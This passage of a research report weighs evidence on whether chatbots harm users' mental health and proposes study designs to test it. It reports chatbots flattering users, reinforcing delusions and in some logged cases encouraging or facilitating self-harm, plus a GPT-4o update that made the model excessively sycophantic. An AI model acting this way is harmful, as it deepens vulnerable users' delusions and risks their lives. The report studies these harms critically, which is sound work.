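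The transcripts in these complaints can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and so of whether its safeguards failed, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. Tech Justice Law says the 15-year-old had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, some other explanations are less likely, but teenagers with no known history of such problems died by suicide before chatbots existed. A jury could still find that ChatGPT contributed to one death, as the Los Angeles jury found that Instagram contributed to Kaley's depression.

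The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often such deaths happen, because lawyers choose cases with striking transcripts. Lawsuits also don't account for any suicides that chatbots prevented.

### Nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people

Researchers led by Jared Moore at Stanford studied the conversations themselves in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen users or their families shared 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with ChatGPT. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The users believed, for example, that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or had brought a chatbot to life.

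An AI model labelled every message using 28 categories. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. The researchers manually checked every message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

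That last figure is alarming whatever caused the users' distress, because a chatbot should never do this. The 70% is harder to interpret without a comparison group. Chatbots may flatter people just as often when helping them with a cover letter. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study can describe delusional conversations but not show which features distinguish them from other conversations.

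Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people recruited in the same way to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. The model includes influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. It fitted the logs much better than a version without influence from chatbot to user. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot influenced users less strongly but for longer. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest overall.

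"Longer" here means only a few messages. The chatbot's direct influence on the user halved in less than one turn, and less than a tenth of it remained by the third turn.

The result also doesn't prove that the chatbots made anyone more delusional. A man who hasn't slept for three days might spend the night telling ChatGPT about his new engine, with both of them writing delusional messages until he falls asleep. The chatbot's messages would help to predict his next ones even if he would have filled a notebook with the same ideas without the chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for his own earlier messages, but it relies on labels assigned by an AI. When the AI labelled a user's message delusional, human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. As with depression scores in the cohort studies, adjusting for an imperfect measure only partly adjusts for the man's state of mind.

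Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could affect their results. They write that an experiment varying how a chatbot responds to deluded people would provide better evidence but would be unethical. Researchers can safely experiment on the chatbot instead. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives newer models 677 conversation histories taken from 18 users' transcripts and checks how they reply. In these tests, current chatbots still show behaviours typical of these spirals. This method tests whether a product has improved, but not how its replies affect people.

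*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has collected almost 450 stories. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations in these stories began with someone seeking therapy. Most of the stories involve ChatGPT, but it also has the most users, so this doesn't show that it is the most dangerous chatbot.

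### Searching psychiatric records

Psychiatric records avoid some of this self-selection, because the patients didn't come forward to complain about chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was worsening delusions.

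That is about 7 patients in every 10,000, but the figure doesn't measure risk. As PsyPost points out, doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who happened to bring them up. The true number could be much higher. But some of the 38 might have got worse anyway, and the psychiatrists had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots. Harmful cases became more common in the notes over time, but Østergaard says in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase.

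He nevertheless argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible as advice to patients, because a warning has little downside and a chatbot that agrees with a paranoid person could plausibly do harm. But the study can't show how large the risk is.

### More than a million users a week

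OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

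These numbers don't show that ChatGPT causes crises. Suppose that 1% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, and that each does so for eight weeks. Then about 0.15% of people would be planning suicide in any given week even if ChatGPT didn't exist. If all of them told ChatGPT, OpenAI would get its 0.15% even if the product had no effect. If only half of them did, the same 0.15% would mean that suicidal planning was twice as common among users as among people in general, but that could be because people in crisis are more likely to use ChatGPT.

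A comparison group of non-users would help, but OpenAI can't produce one from its own logs, which cover only people who use ChatGPT. Researchers would need to measure crises the same way in users and non-users, for example from hospital records.

Chatbots also have so many users that many will come to severe harm for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026. At a suicide rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, about 1,700 of them would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some would have discussed their plans with it.

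False alarms could also inflate some of OpenAI's figures. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania, the false alarms alone would come to 0.10% of users, more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported. The real error rate must be lower, but it could still be high enough to distort the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

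OpenAI also reports that an update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This measures what ChatGPT writes, and the company didn't report whether fewer users went on to harm themselves.

### Harm to some users, help to others

The same figure of 1.2 million people a week could be evidence of danger or of an opportunity to help. A chatbot that agrees with everything might strengthen a delusion or make death seem reasonable. But someone who is suicidal at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot can give them the number of a crisis line. Mills Rodrigo cites a US government study in which 40% of adolescents with major depression had received no treatment.

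There is some experimental evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. Demand effects may explain part of the difference. The trial also tested supervised use of a therapy chatbot, so its result may not apply to months of late-night conversations with ChatGPT.

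ChatGPT could cause some suicide attempts and prevent others. If talking to it led 1 in 10,000 of the 1.2 million to attempt suicide and dissuaded 2 in 10,000, it would cause 120 attempts a week and prevent 240. There would be fewer attempts overall, but the families of the 120 people harmed each week would still have a legitimate complaint.

### Starting with the people who were harmed

A case-control study lets researchers study a rare event without following half a million people. They start with people who have had the event (the cases), find similar people who haven't (the controls), and compare what share of each group had used a chatbot beforehand.

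Suppose the cases are people whom hospitals treated after a suicide attempt, and that 30% of controls had used a chatbot heavily in the previous month. If heavy use doubles the odds of an attempt, about 46% of cases will have used one heavily. With 140 people in each group, the expected result is:

| Heavy use in the previous month | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65 | 42 |
| No | 75 | 98 |

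The odds ratio is (65 / 75) / (42 / 98), or about 2. For a rare event, this is almost the same as the relative risk. A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but its 95% interval would still run from about 1.2 to 3.3. A rarer exposure would require far more people. If only 3% of controls talked to a companion chatbot every night, researchers would need about 830 cases and 830 controls.

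Chat logs would make such a study much better. A grieving parent is likely to search her son's phone and remember every mention of a chatbot, while the parents of a healthy boy may have no idea what he uses. Logs remove this recall bias, but they can introduce selection bias if some people refuse to share them. Suppose chatbots have no effect, and 30% of both cases and controls are heavy users. If every case's family shares the logs but half of the heavy-using controls refuse because their chats are embarrassing, the odds ratio will be 2 instead of 1. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking for the dates and lengths of chats before asking for their content.

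The hardest problem is that distress can increase chatbot use just before a crisis, so depression could cause both a person's nightly chats and their suicide attempt. Researchers could exclude chats from the few weeks before the attempt, but this would also hide any harm that happens quickly. Or they could choose controls who were in similar distress, such as patients at the same clinic who did not attempt suicide.

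A more informative study would include only people who had told a chatbot they were suicidal, and test whether those who later attempted suicide had received worse replies than those who did not. The replies would depend partly on what each person wrote, so researchers would have to compare people who had sent similar messages.

### Comparing people with themselves

Epidemiologists developed the self-controlled case series to study vaccine side effects. It includes only people who had the event being studied, and tests whether the event was more common during their exposed periods than at other times. Because the method compares people with themselves, their genes, childhood and long-standing illnesses can't confound the result.

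Suppose that 100 people go to hospital with mania once each during a year, and that each has eight weeks of heavy chatbot use and 44 weeks without it. If use made no difference, about 15 of the admissions would fall in the heavy weeks. If 27 do, the relative rate is:

(27 / 8) / (73 / 44) ≈ 2

People often sleep less and talk more in the early stages of mania. If that makes them chat all night in the two weeks before they go to hospital, weeks of heavy chatbot use will cluster before admissions even if chatbots do no harm. Researchers can check whether symptoms, such as a drop in sleep recorded by a phone, began before the heavy use did. They can also analyse the last two weeks before admission separately. If all of the excess heavy use falls in those two weeks, the result is ambiguous because early mania could explain it.

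The standard method also assumes that the event doesn't affect later use. That assumption fails if a hospital takes away a patient's phone, and it fails completely for suicide. A related design, the case-crossover study, uses only the time before the event, for example by comparing a person's final week with earlier weeks. It has to allow for the rapid growth in chatbot use, because people are likely to have used chatbots more in any recent week than in an earlier one.

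### Linking use to health records

If chatbot companies shared usage data, researchers could, with users' consent, link it to hospital and death records and compare users with non-users. Finding 235,000 users would be easy, since ChatGPT has more than 890 million every week. The records would also include crises that nobody had blamed on a chatbot.

The main difficulty is that people who choose to use a companion chatbot differ from those who don't. Comparing new users of a companion with people who have just started using an AI assistant for work would remove some of these differences, but it wouldn't account for people's tendency to download a companion during a crisis. Researchers should look at each person's health in the months before the download. If hospital visits were already rising then, the companion can't have caused that rise. They could also check an outcome that chatbots can't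 plausibly affect, such as appendicitis. If companion users had higher rates of it too, the groups probably weren't comparable.

People who consent to data linkage may also be healthier than those who don't. Once doctors have read about "AI psychosis", they may ask chatbot users more questions and diagnose them more often. Suicide deaths and emergency admissions are less vulnerable to this bias than outpatient diagnoses.

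### Reporting suspected harms

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers without requiring proof that the drug was responsible, then look for unusual patterns. Suppose a regulator for chatbots receives 1,000 reports about one companion app, of which 60 involve delusions, and 9,000 about other chatbots, of which 180 do. The reporting odds ratio is (60 / 940) / (180 / 8,820), or about 3. That would be a reason to investigate the app, but it wouldn't show that its users were three times as likely to become delusional.

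Most people never report a harm, and a lawsuit or a television documentary can cause a flood of reports about one product. People also report chatbots that someone was using heavily just before a crisis, when distress would have increased their use. A reporting system can't correct for this, but it can reveal a new kind of harm within weeks, or a jump in complaints after a company changes its model. It can also supply cases for the other kinds of study.

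Parts of such a system already exist. California's companion chatbot law calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Mills Rodrigo. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on borderline events as well as confirmed harms. Researchers could then compare conversations that ended in a crisis with similar ones that didn't, including those in which the chatbot may have helped.

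## Study designs that could settle the questions about chatbots

Health records and case-control studies suit rare events such as suicide. For more common outcomes, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, researchers can run randomised trials, but most of those so far have been too short or too small to settle much. Researchers will also need more than one kind of trial, because taking a chatbot away from a daily user, giving one to someone who has never tried it and changing how the chatbot behaves each estimate a different effect. The designs below are this report's own suggestions unless a source is named.

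### What is different about chatbots

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. One reason may be interference, in which one participant's treatment affects other people in the trial. Interference is less of a problem with chatbots because most conversations involve only one person, so most chatbot trials can randomise individuals. The exceptions are cases where a chatbot replaces another person, such as an aunt someone would have asked for a dumpling recipe, or where a whole class has stopped helping one another because everyone asks ChatGPT.

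A chatbot's log also contains nearly the whole exposure, meaning every word that the user and the chatbot wrote, and when. As Masiello points out, many chatbots already let users export their logs, so researchers can collect them without the company's help. The logs don't include deleted chats or conversations with other chatbots.

A chatbot can change within months, so a year-long trial may begin with one product and end with another. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user, and the average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University have argued in *Science* that research on digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle" that moves too slowly to hold companies to account. One remedy is a standing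 trial, in which researchers keep the same recruitment and questionnaires and add a group for each new model. Doctors tested Covid-19 treatments this way, adding new drugs to a trial that was already running.

People who have never used AI are also becoming scarce. In a survey that Mills Rodrigo cites, 52% of Americans used AI chatbots every week. Zhao and colleagues expect adoption experiments to get harder as non-users become fewer. The people who still avoid AI will probably also be less and less typical. Companionship is a partial exception, since two-thirds of the British adults in Kirk's main trial had not used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

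### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* SDs, a trial with two equal groups needs this many people in each:

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Trials that randomise whole year groups, like the one in Bradford, need more. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between year groups and not within them. With *m* pupils in each year group, the sample has to grow by a factor of

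1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For year groups of 100 and a ρ of 0.02, this is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the trial needs about three times as many pupils.

| Effect to detect | People per arm, randomising individuals | Pupils per arm, randomising year groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 | 520 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 1,170 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 4,680 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 13,000 |

Adding pupils from the same year groups hardly helps. With this ρ, a year group of 100 provides as much information as 34 unrelated pupils, and a year group of any size provides no more than 50 unrelated pupils would. Recruiting more schools is a better use of money.

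These numbers are for a trial in which nobody drops out and researchers compare only the final scores. If participants' starting scores correlate at 0.7 with their final scores, adjusting for the starting scores cuts the required sample by about half. If a fifth of participants drop out, the trial has to recruit a quarter more people.

Some recent trials were designed to detect only large effects. Zhao's team planned to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, as did Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the first Character.AI study, used 0.10 as its smallest effect of interest. A trial with 175 people per group has only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect that small.

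### Five questions and five designs

| Question | Who is compared | Length | Main outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a chatbot do to its existing users? | Users who stop, and users who stop for a day | 12 weeks | Loneliness, depression, time with other people | Dropout and expectations |
| What does gaining access do? | People with and without a free offer | 6 months | Loneliness, number of close friends | Few people accept the offer |
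| What does memory, warmth or flattery do? | Users of one product with and without the feature | 1 year | Loneliness, dependence, satisfaction with friends | The company controls the product |
| What happens when a whole peer group cuts down? | Year groups with and without limits | One school term | Loneliness, asking classmates for help | It takes dozens of schools |
| What do years of use do to minors? | Young people of the same age with different years of access | 5 years or more | Depression, friendships, hospital visits | Weak enforcement and no data from before |

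### Longer breaks for existing users

Zhao's ChatGPT experiment is a good model for studying the first question. A follow-up should last about 12 weeks, long enough for the novelty of asking people for help to wear off. It should recruit companion users separately from people who mainly use an assistant for work. For companion users, it would estimate the effect on loneliness of going 12 weeks rather than one day without companion chatbots, among adults who use one daily and are willing to stop if paid.

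A trial as precise for its size as Zhao's could detect an effect of 0.10 SD with only about 400 people finishing in each group. With 1,570 in each, it could also detect a difference of 0.10 SD between the effects on heavier and lighter users. Paying 1,570 people to stay off AI for 12 weeks would cost about $750,000 at the $40 a week that Zhao's team paid.

To reduce the uneven dropout that weakened the original trial, a new one should offer both groups the same large bonus for completing the final survey, on top of whatever it pays people to stop.

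A complete break from an AI assistant takes away help with work as well as any companionship it provides, so a third group could keep using ChatGPT for practical tasks while software blocks personal conversations. If loneliness fell as much in this group as in the group that stopped completely, the personal conversations would be the likelier cause. If it fell only in the group that stopped completely, that would support Zhao's idea that practical use replaces small requests people would otherwise make of each other.

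To limit demand effects, researchers should also measure outcomes that depend less on participants' beliefs about the break, such as the number of calls and messages to other people that their phones record.

### Offering access at random

Breaks can't show what happens when someone starts using a chatbot. Many people would refuse to let researchers assign them to a companion for six months, but researchers can randomise an offer instead, such as a free subscription. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. People can accept or ignore the offer, and the researchers compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't, whatever they chose to do. Then they calculate:

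effect of use = effect of the offer / difference in uptake

Suppose 40% of people who get the offer use the companion, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the offer raises average loneliness by 0.03 SD. If the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to use the companion, and discourages nobody from using it, the whole 0.03 comes from the 30% who use it because of the offer. Their loneliness must have risen by an average of 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.10 SD.

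The 0.10 applies only to that 30%. It doesn't apply to people who would have downloaded the app anyway, who may be the loneliest, or to people who would never try it.

The design also needs a huge sample. If an offer changes average loneliness by 0.03 SD, detecting that change requires about 17,400 people in each group, 11 times as many as a trial would need if everyone did what the researchers asked.

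Dividing by 0.3 also more than triples any bias. In one of De Freitas's experiments, people who only answered daily questionnaires became less lonely, so friendly reminder emails might reduce loneliness even if nobody opens the app. The comparison group should therefore get an equivalent offer, such as a subscription to word games, with the same number of emails.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a related trial, in which researchers at several institutions randomly assigned students to a wellbeing programme that used AI. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but students assigned to the programme improved slightly faster (a standardised coefficient of −0.03, *p* = .038). This result is a reason to expect small effects when researchers analyse everyone they assigned, but it is weak evidence about Character.AI, which is an entertainment product.

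Because basic versions of AI assistants are free, a trial that randomly offers access would have to offer a paid subscription. It would therefore estimate the effect of better access rather than the effect of having any access at all.

### Switching a feature on or off

Researchers have already randomised chatbots' warmth, memory and flattery for a few days or weeks. In Kirk's main trial, the difference in emotional health between people using warmer and colder chatbots was 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. Memory of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD, −0.11 to −0.01).

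Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some used answers from a questionnaire and some had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But after five days a chatbot has little to remember, so the study can't show what happens after a year of conversations.

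The evidence on flattery is a stronger reason to run longer trials. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week longitudinal study of 1,364 participants. The flattery group was 0.20 SD less satisfied with real-life social contact than the neutral group, but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Three weeks may be too short for a change in feelings to affect how often people see their friends.

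A company could test this by reducing flattery for most of its users while a random holdout group keeps the existing version for a year. Technology companies already use holdout groups to measure how product changes affect revenue. The company could also randomise memory and warmth, creating eight versions of the product. Each feature's average effect would still come from comparing half the participants with the other half, so testing three features would need no more people than testing one.

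Millions of people use these products, but most ignore surveys. If 5% respond, the company would have to invite about 87,000 users per group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. If people who like their version are more likely to respond, the comparison will also be biased. Users who dislike their version may switch to a competitor, so researchers should also try to survey those who leave.

The holdout group should receive every safety fix, even if this makes the comparison less clean. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, excessively flattering. OpenAI reversed it within days. Keeping some users on that version for a year would have been wrong, even if the data had been very useful.

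Companies also have a commercial reason not to run these trials. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots side by side, 54.6% preferred to keep using the flattering one. Masiello suggests that researchers build their own chatbots to test, for example, whether reminders to take a break get people to stop and whether stopping helps. Researchers would then not have to rely on the companies, but few people would use a research chatbot for a year the way they use ChatGPT.

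### Limiting a whole year group

A trial modeled on the Bradford trial of social media limits could have friends cut back on chatbots together. For one term, an app would block companion chatbots and personal conversations with assistants in some year groups, but still allow assistants for schoolwork. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would take about 47 year groups in each arm, or more than 30 schools if each contributed three.

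Limiting only half the pupils in some year groups would show how much it matters that friends take part. These invented loneliness scores, on which lower is better, show how that works:

| Year group | Pupils with limits | Pupils without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has limits | | 10.0 |
| A random half have limits | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Everybody has limits | 9.5 | |

In the mixed year groups, pupils with limits score only 0.1 points better than their classmates. But the classmates have also improved by 0.1 points, perhaps because more people come to them for help. When everybody has limits, scores rise by 0.5 points. A trial that compared only the two halves of the mixed year groups would miss four-fifths of that gain.

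Adding this third kind of year group would increase the trial's size by half. It would be worth adding only if a smaller study first showed that pupils turn to one another when they can't use a chatbot. Pupils can also get around limits by using a sibling's laptop, so researchers should ask about other devices.

### Age limits and withdrawn models

Researchers can't randomly assign children to five years with or without a companion chatbot. The best substitute is to study changes that companies and governments make for their own reasons.

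In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would first limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end their access to it by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Researchers could compare how 17-year-old and 18-year-old users changed over the following months. This would estimate the effect of losing access on teenagers who already had it, not the effect of growing up with a companion chatbot.

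The comparison has two practical problems. Companies' records of who is under 18 are unreliable, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement as so weak that children can easily sign up with a false age. The restriction also came too quickly for most researchers to survey users beforehand. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public study that had surveyed the same minors before and after the restriction.

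The retirement of GPT-4o poses a different problem, because users didn't all lose the model on the same date. OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after protests, and scheduled its final withdrawal for February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Free users lost the model first, but they differ from paying users.

Do and colleagues catalogued 30 such changes between February 2023 and May 2026, including both of these. For 19 of them, they compared posts in Reddit forums about the products during the 90 days before and the 14 days after. They used forums on films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa as controls for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post sounded anxious rose by 10% after a change (95% interval 0% to 21%), and the odds that it sounded suicidal rose by 12% (−1% to 25%). Loneliness rose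 more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their chats.

These results are a good reason to warn users and help them prepare, but they probably exaggerate the typical reaction. Except when users lost access completely, Do's team included a change only if there was evidence that it had upset people. The posts also can't show whether any individual got worse, because contented users may stop posting while distressed ones start.

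Grief after a chatbot is withdrawn shows that people were attached to it, but not whether it had been good for them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which treats Replika's removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment, has the same limitation. It examines mourning and mental health after a sudden loss, which could affect people quite differently from never having had the feature.

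An age limit that stays in force could eventually answer the question about years of use. Suppose a state bars under-18s from companion chatbots. Someone who is 17 and a half when the ban starts loses six months of access, and someone who is 13 loses five years. If other states adopt limits later or not at all, researchers can compare 18-year-olds who had access for different lengths of time.

This will work only if the limits change what teenagers do. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6am, and research suggested the law had no effect, according to Mansfield and colleagues. Researchers should therefore measure use as well as mental health. If a limit does reduce use, they can divide its effect on mental health by the reduction in use, as in an encouragement design.

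They also need surveys that start before the limits take effect. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* describes a possible model. Stanford's Social Media Lab is evaluating the law by surveying more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15 and a parent of each. The team surveyed them before the law took effect and three months after, and plans to survey them again at six months, one year and two years. Mansfield and colleagues suggest adding better measures of technology use to existing cohorts, such as the American ABCD study and a British household panel.

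US state laws have already created some smaller experiments. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, Mills Rodrigo reports, and Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026. California's law requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Comparing these states would test the effect of the reminders, but not the effect of using an AI companion.

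Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. The ban could have been a natural experiment on a whole country, but no survey was in place. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to study productivity, not wellbeing, and noted the lack of reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT.

### Trials with minors

Few ethics boards would let researchers give a 14-year-old a companion chatbot to see whether it harms her. Researchers can more easily justify randomising changes that are likely to make chatbot use safer, such as time limits or less flattery.

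Taking a chatbot away can be risky, though. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes someone who lost access under an age restriction: "The app helped me manage my mental health". A trial should screen out teenagers in crisis, tell the others in advance when they will lose access, and give them a person to contact. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, advance warning reduced people's feelings of loss when researchers ended an AI interaction, especially among those most attached. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if either group gets worse.

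Requiring a parent's permission can also bias the sample, because a boy who talks to a chatbot about problems at home may not want to ask. An ethics board might accept a 16-year-old's consent alone for an anonymous survey, but it should normally require a parent's consent as well for a trial that removes a source of support.

### Logs, the law and independence

Mansfield and colleagues recommend data donation. Privacy laws in the UK, California and Japan give people the right to a copy of their own data, which they can pass on to researchers. People seem more willing to share usage records than conversations. In the first Character.AI study, 21% of participants donated their chats. In the follow-up to Zhao's experiment, 74% shared their usage records, which showed when and how much they used ChatGPT. The studies differed in other ways, but it makes sense to ask all participants for usage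 records and let them choose separately whether to share their conversations.

Researchers could answer many questions without reading anyone's chats. Software on the participant's own computer could sort conversations into work, advice and companionship, and send only the totals. That would also protect the people participants mention. A girl who asks for advice about her boyfriend may reveal his secrets as well as her own, although Masiello argues that a chatbot log involves only the user's privacy.

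The timing of a request for chat logs also matters. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants for their Replika chats only at the end of the trial, because people might talk differently if they expected researchers to read the conversation.

In Europe, researchers may also gain a legal route to company data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The rules include independent audits and access to data. But they apply to ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, so it is unclear how much researchers will learn about personal conversations. The decision also doesn't cover companion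 apps such as Replika.

Even with access to a company's data, researchers need its cooperation to randomise a product's features. Mansfield and colleagues propose placing independent researchers inside companies, with clear rules for disclosing conflicts of interest on either side of the debate. The researchers should also control the random assignment and the analysis, and the company should have no right to block publication.

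### Agreeing in advance what would change your mind

Even a large, independent trial may not end an argument if each side can explain away the result. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggested something similar for expert reports.

Suppose one researcher believes that companion chatbots make people lonelier by displacing friends, and another believes that they comfort people who have nobody else. They agree to run the 12-week deactivation trial, with loneliness as the main outcome and 0.10 SD as the smallest average effect that matters. Before recruiting anyone, they sign up to these rules:

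- If the whole 95% interval shows less loneliness among the people who stopped, the second researcher accepts that the chatbots make regular users lonelier on average.
- If the whole interval shows more loneliness among them, the first accepts that the chatbots relieve loneliness on average.
- If the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, both accept that any average effect is too small to matter.
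- If none of these happens, both say that the trial was inconclusive.

An interval from 0.02 to 0.08 would satisfy two of the rules, so the researchers would agree that the effect is real but too small to matter. If the true effect is zero, they would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting the third rule. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take only 1,570 per group, so a trial planned only to find harm could easily be too small to give reassurance.

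The two researchers would also have to agree beforehand on which objections they will not accept after the trial. The first might say afterwards that 12 weeks was too short for people to rebuild friendships, and the second might say that people reported less loneliness because they expected to feel less lonely. Both objections are reasonable before the trial, when the team can still lengthen it or add phone records. A researcher who thinks no affordable trial could overcome an objection should say so before anyone spends the money.
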